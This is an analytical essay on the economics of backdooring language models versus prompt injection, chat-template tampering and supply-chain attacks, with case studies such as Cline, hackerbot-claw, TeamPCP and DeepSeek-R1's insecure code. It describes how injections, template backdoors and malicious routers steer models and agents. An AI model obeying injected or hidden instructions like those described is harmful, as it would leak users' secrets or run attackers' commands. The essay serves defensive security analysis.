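An outsider who wants to publish a backdoored model has to start from an open-weight one, and these tend to have the weakest defences. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's safety tests, which cover much more than injection. In a November 2026 contest reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models, and not only by injection. Their success rate ranged from 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family.

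A developer who runs a stranger's model may already be easy to attack with a plain injected instruction. To judge whether a backdoor is worthwhile, the attacker has to count only what it would gain beyond what the instruction would gain from the same people.

Suppose 100 copies of a backdoored model read a text the attacker has planted, each success is worth $200, and the payload works 90% of the time. The backdoor brings in $18,000. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, web agents without poisoned training obeyed hidden instructions 41% of the time. At that rate, a hidden instruction would bring in $8,200 from 100 copies without the backdoor, so the backdoor adds $9,800, which would cover a fixed cost of $5,000. If the instruction worked 70% of the time, the backdoor would add only $4,000 and the attacker would lose money on it.

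The instruction also works on other models, where the trigger has no effect. If another 10,000 agents running those models read the text and 1% of them obey it, the attacker gets 100 more successes, worth $20,000.

Claude and GPT models resist injected instructions far better, so a backdoor in one of them would add much more, but an outsider has very little chance of planting one. These models still aren't immune to injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks.

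### Using a backdoor to make an injection work

An attacker can also combine a backdoor with prompt injection. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) tests models with a backdoor that makes them obey injected instructions, using four tasks: phishing, advertising, revealing the system prompt, and following injected instructions in general. The attack did far more damage than earlier injections. One common defence trains a model to rank instructions from its developer and user above anything it reads in a document. This had worked against ordinary injections but failed against the combined attack. Defences designed for backdoors also failed against it.

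The researchers had the resources to test only models with about 8 billion parameters, and they note that the attack depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisons. They designed the poisoned data to test how harmful such an attack could be, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a dishonest data supplier could expect. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar effect in their poisoned shop and web agents.

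Combining a backdoor with prompt injection, by training the model to obey injected instructions, lets the attacker choose the payload after publishing the model. An ordinary backdoor has a fixed payload, so if it sends data to a particular server and the hosting company shuts that server down, every copy of the backdoor becomes useless. With the combination, the attacker can write new instructions, but has to pay for the backdoor and also get text to each victim's model. That expense makes sense only if the model would refuse a plain injection and the attacker can influence its training.

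### What each attack costs and leaves behind

The third premise is easiest to defend when the target is a poorly protected agent. An injection may then require only writing a comment. Even a demonstration model with a backdoor takes a skilled person about a day to make, and the attacker then has to find users for it.

Finding an injection that works on a leading agent can take much more effort. In tests against GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red produced a successful injection in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Injection would be easy for a criminal with GPT-Red's abilities, but one who had to write attacks by hand would fail in most scenarios. Success was also uncommon in the November contest, where only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model.

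An injection can stop working when the developer updates the model, and the owner of the web page that contains it can delete it. A backdoor in a model on someone's laptop lasts as long as they keep using that copy. If people typically keep the model for a year, a backdoor that costs $5,000 is cheaper only if finding and replacing injections would cost more than about $417 a month.

Even this comparison overstates the advantage of a backdoor with a planted trigger. The backdoor stays in the model, but the attacker still has to get the trigger to each victim, and a page owner can delete it as easily as an injected instruction. The attacker avoids placing text repeatedly only if the trigger occurs naturally. Some injections also outlast a single conversation because the assistant stores them in its memory.

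An injection leaves behind text that describes what the attacker wanted, often including the address where stolen data was to be sent. A defender who finds the text can block that address and search for the same wording elsewhere, but the victim may never look for it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analysed a large public contest in attacking agents, point out that users tend to see only the agent's final response, so an injection can do harm without the user noticing.

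An investigator learns much less from a planted trigger than from an injected prompt, and a naturally occurring trigger leaves no text from the attacker. But the backdoored model is also evidence. Anyone who still has the file can test it, and the hub has a record of which account published it. After a successful theft, an attacker can delete a comment containing an injected prompt but can't recall a model that 2,000 people have downloaded.

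### When the attacker distributes the model

Someone who publishes a model already controls everything in the download. They don't need to place text in front of each user, so the argument for plain injection seems not to apply. But a publisher can include a hidden instruction with the model, which is much easier than training a backdoor into it. (They can also include ordinary malware.)

Before a chat model processes a conversation, a small program called a chat template puts it into a fixed format that marks where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. The template usually comes with the model, and most users never look at it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that in one common file type the template is in the same file as the weights and loads automatically. An attacker can change the template without access to the training process or the victim's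 machine.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tests backdoors planted in chat templates. The researchers altered the templates of 18 models from seven families so that a trigger in the input would add a hidden instruction, and ran the models in four programs. When the instruction was to answer falsely, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. When it was to include a web address chosen by the attacker, the address appeared in more than 80% of triggered answers. Without the trigger, the models performed as well as before. The altered files passed every automated security scan on the largest platform for sharing open-weight models.

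*BadTemplate* (2026) applies the same idea to models that classify text. The altered template adds the attacker's instruction to the system prompt.

The attack that these papers call a backdoor leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is closer to a prompt injection that comes with the model and, unlike text on a web page, enters the input without a retrieval step.

The payloads in the ICLR paper would earn a thief little on their own. Usually nobody will pay for a wrong fact, and a web address is worth something only if the user visits it and then loses money there. Still, the trigger worked about as reliably as the weight backdoors in *Kerkoporta*, and it required no training.

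An altered template saves at most the cost of making a backdoored model. If that is $500 of a $5,000 total and the rest goes on finding users, the total falls by no more than 10%. A more useful advantage is that the attacker can offer an exact copy of a popular model with its original abilities intact, whereas the *Kerkoporta* models lost some of theirs in training.

A template is also easier to check than weights, because it is readable text. A hub could compare each uploaded template with the original developer's and flag any differences. A user could replace the template with the official one, which would remove the hidden instruction but not a backdoor in the weights. A company that fine-tunes the model may make this swap without suspecting an attack. For now, altered templates get past the scans, so a publisher who wants money has little reason to train a backdoor, but that would change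 if hubs started checking templates.

### Where a backdoor still adds something

A backdoor is most useful compared with prompt injection when the victim supplies the trigger and the attacker can't get text into the model's input. One example is an agent that works only on a company's internal files. Another is a speech recognition model that misbehaves when a particular person speaks, because the attacker has no access to that person's audio.

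A backdoor may also be worth planting in a model that resists prompt injection if the attacker can influence its training. A dishonest employee or data supplier might have that influence, but few outsiders would. An attacker who publishes a model might prefer to alter its weights if the hub hosting it checks templates and code, or if likely victims replace the template before using the model.

Better defences against injection would make a backdoor competitive in more cases. If the backdoor's payload works 90% of the time and an injected instruction succeeds 4.20% of the time, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Luna, the trigger succeeds more often only if at least one reader in 21 runs the backdoored model. At Astra's injection success rate of 0.21%, about one in 430 is enough. An unknown publisher may not attract even that many users, and the attacker also has to recover the fixed cost. Injection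 may also never disappear completely, as OpenAI admitted in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

Defences outside the model would affect the choice differently. PYMNTS describes a Microsoft system called FIDES, which uses information-flow control to block injections by fixed rules instead of relying on the model to recognise them. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what software may do with it. For example, it could stop an agent from sending anything out after it has read a stranger's web page. That rule would block a backdoor's payload if the trigger was on the page, just as it would block an instruction there. But if the trigger is a date or the name of the victim's own folder, the agent may have read nothing untrusted, and the rule might not apply. Such defences would give an attacker more reason to choose a naturally occurring trigger, despite the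 greater risk that testers set it off first.

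## What criminals have done so far

If the argument so far is right, criminals who attack AI tools will mostly steal passwords, put malware in software updates and write prompt injections, and will leave models' weights alone. Enough attacks on AI tools have happened since mid-2025 to check this prediction.

### Stealing the right to publish software

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects. Developers download it from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, where anyone with the project's secret publishing token can release a new version. In August 2025 an attacker stole that token and used it to publish eight malicious versions of Nx. BeyondMachines reports that the attacker exploited a flaw that had been in Nx's build pipeline for only a few days. The attacker could extract the token by submitting a pull request with a specially written title.

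According to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), these versions stayed online for just over five hours and stole cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens and login keys. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the malware also checked the victim's machine for an AI assistant such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the assistant to help look for things to steal. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of its kind.

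The malware put what it stole in public repositories. According to BeyondMachines, researchers at the security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files there. Other criminals could have copied them just as easily, and GitHub could cancel the tokens, so the thief had little time to make money from them. None of these accounts shows whether the thief earned anything.

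A month earlier, somebody had put a prompt injection into the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person claiming responsibility said they had submitted a pull request and received administrator credentials. AWS (2025) says in its bulletin that the attacker used an access token to add the malicious code, which then went out automatically in the next release. A syntax error stopped it from running. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all its releases. The attacker would have earned nothing from wiping data even if the code had worked.

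In February 2026, a prompt injection led to the theft of a publishing token. The project behind Cline, a coding agent, used an AI agent to sort incoming issues. According to a blog quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), an attacker put an instruction in an issue's title and the sorting agent followed it. The attacker used the token to release a version of Cline that silently installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the machine.

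StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before the maintainers withdrew that version. The number of machines may be smaller, because automated systems also download packages and some people download the same one repeatedly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. It isn't clear how the attacker meant to profit, since the unwanted program was an ordinary agent that would have needed further instructions to steal anything.

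The attacker reached thousands of downloads by getting just one agent in one pipeline to follow their instructions. A backdoor in a model's weights could have done the same only if the Cline project had been running the attacker's model.

### hackerbot-claw

At the end of February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking build pipelines. It described itself as an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Cohen (*Hackerbot-Claw*, 2026) thinks a person chose the targets and a language model did the rest, partly because some steps happened within seconds and the timing of others matched a person's waking hours.

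The software company Datadog was one of the targets. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the attack and count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments by the account across nine repositories. An ordinary flaw in one of Datadog's pipelines let the attacker run a command. The attacker added a harmless change on a separate branch but couldn't alter the main code, and no secrets leaked. Two prompt injections aimed at an agent that sorted Datadog's issues failed because the agent, which ran Claude, recognised them.

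The attacker also tried to make another project's AI reviewer work against the project by replacing the instruction file that the reviewer reads. Cohen reports that Claude Code refused within 82 seconds, and refused again when the attacker tried a subtler version. The attacker asked for cryptocurrency donations on the account's profile, but neither of the account's wallets had received a payment.

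Investigators disagree about whether hackerbot-claw also broke into Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that checks software for flaws. Cohen says it did, and that it then published a malicious extension under Aqua's name. The extension started any AI assistants it found on a developer's machine, with permission checks off, and told them to collect and send out secrets. But ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), by a researcher at Wiz, calls the story about Trivy false, says a different account stole the credential, and cites Aqua's finding that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the main attacker.

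BoostSecurity Labs also thinks the other account probably stole the credential, but its *20 Days Later* links hackerbot-claw to the use of that credential the next day. Somebody used the credential to create branches in Trivy's repository with the same emoji name that hackerbot-claw gave its own branches. The two accounts may have belonged to one person, or one attacker may have passed the credential to another.

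These investigators couldn't agree on who did what, even though they had public logs with exact times. Someone investigating a possible backdoor after a theft, with only a single laptop to examine, would have much less evidence.

### TeamPCP

The stolen Trivy credential led to a much larger campaign by TeamPCP, a loose group of criminals who break into software projects. Aqua replaced its credentials after the theft but missed some (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos*). On 19 March, TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy, which ran in thousands of build pipelines.

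The group's malware stole credentials from developers, and the group used some of them to publish malicious versions of the developers' own software, which infected more developers. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes how this reached LiteLLM, a gateway that connects software to more than 100 language models. The security firm CloudSEK found that the LiteLLM attack took secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, although the malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes.

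Trend Micro says the March campaign was not specifically aimed at AI infrastructure. LiteLLM was valuable to the attackers because it stores access keys for many services, and TeamPCP's malware took those keys. Anyone who controls a gateway like LiteLLM can also change what a model receives and what it sends back, which would have similar effects to a backdoor without any training.

In May the group broke into GitHub after an employee installed an infected extension, and copied about 3,800 internal repositories. It also published the code of its self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud. It then offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used the code in the biggest attack, measured by how many downloads the infected packages had. This scoring rewards a large N in the profit formula. The group also promised to pay much more for any valuable access that contestants obtained.

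Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026) attributes every version of the Shai-Hulud worm since September 2025 to TeamPCP. According to ramimac.me, however, the original came from someone else and TeamPCP borrowed the name.

### How many Microsoft repositories Miasma reached

On 5 June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in 105 seconds. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) says a worm called Miasma had compromised all 73, but the published evidence supports a weaker claim.

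Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, documents one malicious change, in a project called durabletask. The speed at which the 73 repositories were shut down suggests that GitHub's automated systems did it, and the shutdown doesn't prove that any given repository contained malware. Kurmi also checked 16 similar Microsoft repositories and found them still online, so the shutdown wasn't indiscriminate. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which published the first list of the 73 repositories, called the connection to the worm circumstantial at that stage.

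Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had temporarily removed the repositories while it investigated, and had restored all of them after a review. It notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected content, so at least one repository was infected, but the number of infected repositories could be far below 73.

It is also unclear who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers consider Miasma a variant of the code TeamPCP gave away in May, so anyone could have run it. The malicious change came from a contributor's account that an attacker had already used against durabletask in May. Kurmi offers three possible explanations: nobody had fully replaced the stolen credentials, the worm had stolen new ones, or someone had used another person's credentials and faked the contributor's name.

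The attacker prepared the repository to infect users of four coding tools. For Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the editor VS Code, the attacker added settings that automatically run a program when someone starts work in the project. The attacker used a prompt injection only for Cursor. The settings work however well the model resists manipulation, because the tool runs the program without involving the model. A backdoored model would have had to read a trigger and then issue a working command, and even in the *Kerkoporta* experiments this often failed on unfamiliar projects.

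### What the attackers earned

| Attack | Way in | What the attacker got | Scale | Known earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Access to the extension's code | Nothing, because the code failed | One release | None |
| Nx, August 2025 | Flaw in a build pipeline | Wallets, tokens, keys and files | Over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens | Unknown |
| Cline, February 2026 | Prompt injection in an issue title | An unwanted agent on users' machines | About 4,000 downloads | Unknown |
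| hackerbot-claw, February to March 2026 | Pipeline flaws; prompt injection failed | Control of some pipelines | Nine repositories targeted | No donations |
| TeamPCP, from March 2026 | Stolen credentials, then infected updates | Over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data | Over 1,000 organisations, by police estimates | One suspect charged over $100,000 or more |
| Miasma at Microsoft, June 2026 | A contributor's account, used before | Credentials from anyone who opened the project | One documented infection, 73 repositories disabled | Unknown |

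None of the accounts of these attacks mentions any change to a model's weights.

TeamPCP is the only group for which there is much evidence about money. Flare reports that the group advertised GitHub's internal code for $50,000, then handed it to another group, LAPSUS$, which asked $95,000. The higher price works out to $25 for each of the 3,800 repositories. Flare took these asking prices largely from posts on criminal forums, and there is no confirmation that anybody paid.

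TeamPCP also tried to profit through a ransomware gang called Vect. In March, Vect offered its software to all roughly 300,000 members of a criminal forum and said it would attack the companies that TeamPCP had infected. By late April its website listed two victims, according to research that Flare cites, though other sources say 25. Vect's software had a flaw that permanently destroyed all but small files, so victims had less reason to pay.

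In August 2026, Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that both allegedly received cryptocurrency for their roles. One is charged with dealing in criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more, presumably in Australian dollars. If the group earned only that minimum, it made about $100 for each of the 1,000 organisations. The real total may be much higher, since police allege "significant financial benefit" without giving a sum, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026).

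Police estimated the victims' clean-up costs at hundreds of millions of dollars, more than a thousand times the minimum in that charge. A company deciding what to defend against therefore can't use the attacker's profit to estimate its likely losses.

### Skills, resellers and model files

Criminals have also attacked users through add-ons for models and the software people use to reach them. An agent skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can use to do a new job. In February 2026 the company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills in ClawHub, a public marketplace for OpenClaw users, and found 341 malicious ones. Most of these had instructions for the user to install a supposed prerequisite that was really an infostealer.

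Resellers give attackers another way to reach users. Many people get cheap access to commercial models through a router, a service that passes their requests to the model's developer and returns the answers. *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the answers. Seventeen routers used cloud login details that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet.

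A dishonest reseller can do almost anything a backdoor can do, and can change the attack at any time. Two of the routers attacked only under particular conditions, much as a backdoor activates only on its trigger. But the reseller sees every request and can choose when to act, so t doesn't depend on chance. The model is unmodified, so testing a copy obtained directly from the developer won't reveal the attack.

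People who upload models to hubs come closest to the attacker in the *Kerkoporta* scenario, because they can publish any model they like, including one with a backdoor in its weights. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. The danger was in code that ran when somebody loaded the file, and in one case it gave a stranger control of the machine. In 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two more, packaged in a way that Hugging Face's scanner missed. Some of these uploads look like researchers' experiments, so the counts overstate the number of criminals.

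The profit formula suggests why an uploader would prefer this. In the earlier invented example with 2,000 copies, a backdoor whose trigger reaches one copy in 100 brings in $400. Code that runs on loading needs neither a trigger nor an agent. Even if scanners and safer file formats protect 95% of users, it runs on 100 machines. If it works half the time and each success is again worth $200, it brings in

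100 × 0.5 × $200 = $10,000

Malware's advantage over a backdoor depends on the file format people use to store models. Some newer formats hold only the weights and can't run code when loaded. If everybody used them, malware that runs on loading would stop working, but a backdoor in the weights would still work. For now, enough people load older formats to make malware, the simpler attack, worth trying.

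### Whether anyone has used a backdoor in the weights

As of early December 2026, no public report shows a criminal making money from a backdoor in a model's weights. This agrees with what Matsuoka and Semgrep found earlier in the year. Researchers produced the known working examples, such as PoisonGPT, and the flaw in DeepSeek-R1 was probably accidental.

Criminals may be avoiding these backdoors because they don't pay, or using them without anybody noticing.

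Attackers' choices so far suggest that backdoors aren't worth the effort. TeamPCP controlled software between users and their models but used it to steal keys. People who could upload any model they wanted chose ones with code that runs when the model is loaded. Most criminals haven't even adopted prompt injection, which takes much less work than a backdoor and which Khodayari and Acharya found is still rare on the web. An attacker who wants to avoid work would make these choices while stolen passwords still bring in money.

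"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about attacks on machine learning in general. Researchers often attack a model using its gradients, which show how to change an input to affect the output most. Apruzzese and colleagues examined real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, that required no knowledge of the detector's internal calculations. Training a backdoor takes more skill than using gradients or altering a logo, although AI coding assistants have made it much easier since that study.

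There is also evidence that victims could miss a backdoor. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that 25 of the 28 organisations interviewed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Many companies have since hired people to secure these systems, but even these companies lack a reliable test for backdoors, as Semgrep noted.

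An investigator could also blame the theft on a prompt injection, which can leave the same trail of commands. If the victim wipes the laptop and downloads a newer model, which is sensible after a break-in, they destroy the best evidence.

The lack of cases is stronger evidence against such attacks if they would have involved many thefts. Suppose an investigator has a 1% chance of tracing any one theft to the weights. At $200 per theft, an attacker needs 25 thefts to recover a fixed cost of $5,000. The chance that investigators trace at least one of those 25 is about 22%, so an operation that just breaks even would usually go unnoticed. If ten criminals each did this, there would be 250 thefts and about a 92% chance that investigators would have traced at least one.

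On these invented numbers, a few small operations could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large and profitable trade would probably have been discovered. The 1% chance may be too high while few investigators check the model. At 0.1%, ten such operations would have about a 22% chance of discovery. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence by itself that backdoors don't pay. Capable attackers keep choosing other methods, which is stronger evidence.

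### How to tell the two explanations apart

Investigators could start by keeping the model file after a theft. They could then replay the recorded session in a sealed environment, once with the victim's copy of the model and once with the original developer's. If only the victim's copy issued the harmful command, that would suggest the weights were the cause. If both did, the cause was probably an instruction in the text. Investigators would have to reproduce the date, the folder names and anything else that might be a trigger, and repeat each test many times, since models don't always respond the same way.

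Someone could also run popular community models as agents on decoy machines that contain fake passwords and watch for attempts to use them. The researchers who tested routers did something similar with their cloud logins. The decoys would need realistic files and months of varied work to have much chance of supplying a naturally occurring trigger, and they would almost never contain a rare trigger that an attacker has to plant. Finding no attempts would therefore be evidence mainly against backdoors with naturally occurring triggers, which are the most dangerous to ordinary users.

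Criminal markets might provide more evidence, because anyone selling access to backdoored models would have to advertise it and persuade buyers that it works. A steady trade in such access would suggest that backdoors pay and that victims are failing to detect them, while a few advertisements that attract no buyers would suggest the opposite. Forum posts are poor evidence of sales, as the asking prices for GitHub's code show, but they indicate what criminals think they can sell.

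Blocking simpler attacks could also test whether backdoors are rare or common but undetected. If hubs stopped accepting files that can run code and developers fixed the common pipeline flaws, those attacks would earn less. Criminals who had avoided backdoors only because other attacks were easier would have a reason to try them, and cases should begin to appear. If backdoors were already common, investigators would find about as many as before.

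Data from seized computers could provide more direct evidence of whether a particular group has tried backdooring a model and whether it made money. When police announced the TeamPCP arrests, they had taken about 100 terabytes of data from one address and were still reviewing it. Records showing that a group had made money from a backdoored model would show that victims had missed the backdoor. The best evidence yet that backdoors don't pay would be records of a group trying one and giving up, particularly if its members had written down why.

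## Attackers who want something other than money

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley limits the profit condition to people who attack for money and notes that other attackers often have what they want as soon as they get in. For example, a spy has succeeded after copying a secret document, while a thief still has to find a buyer for it.

These attackers still have to decide whether the effort is worthwhile. If p is the chance that the operation achieves its aim, V is what the aim is worth to the attacker and F is the cost, they need

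p × V > F

In a made-up example, a spy agency spends $2 million on a backdoor to get information it values at $100 million. The backdoor is worth the money if its chance of success is above 2%. A thief who earns $200 per machine would need 10,000 successes to recover the same $2 million. But if the agency's chance of success is one in 1,000, the expected value is only $100,000, far less than the backdoor cost.

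A saboteur may want a payload that is useless to a thief, such as one that deletes data. The *Kerkoporta* backdoor deleted a project's files, and an attacker tried to make Amazon's coding assistant wipe users' data.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank states as the most likely to tamper with leading AI models, and insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They leave ordinary criminals off the list because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. One of their examples is a military drone that passes every test but doesn't engage targets with a certain visual marker. The enemy could trigger the backdoor by painting the marker on a vehicle.

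An attacker may also plant a backdoor just to show that it is possible. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek-R1 learned from it, and that users could then get around the model's safeguards. If that is right, one person poisoned a widely used open model, although Semgrep found no public evidence that anyone had done so. The backdoor would have been worth little to a criminal, who can download a model that doesn't refuse requests for free.

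### XZ Utils

The closest precedent in ordinary software is the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program that many versions of Linux include. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged the volunteer who ran it to hand over control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 added a backdoor.

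On some Linux systems, the compression code loads together with the software that handles remote logins. The backdoor would have let an attacker with a particular secret key run any command on such a machine without logging in. It could have reached an enormous number of servers, but only the key's owner could have used it.

Freund, a software developer, discovered the xz backdoor by chance after noticing that logins were using a lot of processing power and that a debugging tool was reporting odd errors (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). In Freund's test, a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. The infected versions had been out for five weeks and had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux.

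If one skilled person worked on this full time for 29 months at $200,000 a year (an invented salary), the work cost about $480,000. A thief making $200 per machine would need to compromise about 2,400 machines to recover that, but a spy agency might need only one. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, so the case is stronger evidence that some attackers are this patient than that a government was responsible. A criminal planning a few very large thefts might also have been willing to wait that long.

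The attack nearly failed before Freund noticed anything. Five days after the first infected release, another developer proposed a change that would have stopped the compression code from loading with the login software. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, this would have defeated the backdoor. The developer was helping to simplify the software and apparently knew nothing about the attack.

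### What carries over to a model

An attacker could be just as patient with a model, perhaps spending two years becoming a trusted data supplier or helping to maintain a dataset that several developers use. As with XZ Utils, a small contribution to something many others build on could reach far more people than the attacker could persuade directly.

A backdoored model would give the attacker much less control over the result than the XZ backdoor would have. The owner of the XZ key could have picked a server, connected to it over the internet and run any command. With a model, the attacker has to get the trigger into its input, and the payload is usually fixed during training and sometimes fails.

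A language model backdoor is also harder to keep exclusive than the XZ backdoor. Reading the XZ code doesn't help anyone else use its backdoor, because the secret key isn't in the code, while the triggers in published experiments on language models work for anyone who learns them. A spy agency that planted a backdoor in a popular model would have to worry about a rival agency using it, perhaps against the first agency's own government.

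On the other hand, Freund noticed the XZ backdoor because it slowed logins, and a backdoor in a model's weights wouldn't slow the model. It changes the numbers in the model's calculations without adding any calculations. Once Freund was suspicious, Linux distributors could also go back to an older version of XZ, and he and others could trace what the code was doing, but nobody can read a model's weights that way.

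Replacing a backdoored model may not undo the damage. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that adds subtle flaws to American software for nine months before its developer finds out. Companies could switch to a clean model in a day, but they would still have nine months of code they couldn't trust.

### Providers and their employees

A company that already has a popular model can plant a backdoor for almost nothing and doesn't have to find users. But if it runs the model on its own servers, it seldom needs a backdoor. It sees every request and can change the answers to a single customer, as the dishonest resellers did, then stop without leaving a trace in the weights. A backdoor is more useful when customers run their own copies, for example on a government network that the company can't connect to.

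The provider would lose far more from exposure than it would spend on planting the backdoor. Suppose it is worth $10 billion, would lose half of that if anyone discovered the backdoor, and faces a 10% chance of discovery. Its expected loss is $500 million, so it would probably plant a backdoor only for a very valuable aim or because a government forced it to.

A provider can lose business over what it might do. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over the company's limits on how its models are used. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* explains that the term covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic could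 disable its technology or alter its model's behaviour during military operations. This argument didn't depend on anyone having found a backdoor.

Anthropic denies having ties to any adversary and calls the label retaliation. Its lawyer argued that a government that doesn't trust a model can choose not to buy it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A $200 million contract had already collapsed after negotiations failed, and in May a split between two courts was keeping Anthropic out of new defence contracts. The dispute had other causes, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the loss of the $200 million contract, but a provider caught with a real backdoor would presumably lose much more.

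An employee who plants a backdoor reaches the company's users without bearing most of the company's losses, but risks prison. That risk is the main reason Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders below states. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security rules and explain away unusual access. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly with the training data and the weights, where fewer people may be watching them.

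### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

A provider's sabotage can be hard to tell apart from a side effect of training. In November 2025 CrowdStrike published the test described earlier, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation based in Taiwan. They repeated every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in total. They ran the published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results. Another language model graded the code. A person also graded 85 of the responses and agreed with that model 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

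The share of vulnerable code rose from 19% with no description to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

Each description produced 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 at the 19% rate. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses and the descriptions made no difference, about two of the other 120 descriptions would show an increase this large by chance. But mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) and the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority) also made the code significantly less secure. These particular subjects would be unlikely to stand out by chance, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

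The pattern does suggest a motive, because insecure code would make these groups easier for the Chinese government to spy on. But it would be a poor weapon. Mentioning Tibet made only about one response in 12 vulnerable. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, so the attacker would lose nearly half the victims and alert them that something was wrong. And anyone who tried the most obvious political subjects would find the triggers.

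CrowdStrike suspects a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one way makes it behave worse on unrelated tasks. Training the model to follow the Communist Party's positions may have led it to associate certain names with something bad and respond badly to them in general. The tests also included code for organisations run by the Islamic State. If that code was worse too, that would suggest this side effect rather than Chinese sabotage, but CrowdStrike doesn't give a separate figure for it.

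None of this rules out a clumsy attempt at sabotage. Stronger evidence would have to come from DeepSeek's training data or from someone who worked on the model. Testing a similar model trained without the political material would also help, since it should write equally secure code for everyone if CrowdStrike's explanation is right.

### Changing what people think

Some attackers may be more interested in influencing users' opinions than in compromising their computers. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a leading model already in public use regularly consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

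*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a backdoor could change a model's opinions if the attacker built the model and controlled all its training. Its more than 1,000 evaluations covered five methods of making Llama 2, an old open-weight model, more positive or more negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In three methods the topic itself was the trigger, and in the other two the request also had to contain particular words. Another language model rated the answers for negativity from 0 to 1.

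The clean model scored 0.13. The most effective method raised this to 0.53 for both Biden and OpenAI without lowering the model's 46% score on a broad multiple-choice test. A different method reached 0.61 for Biden but cut the test score to 21%, worse than guessing, so few people would keep using that model.

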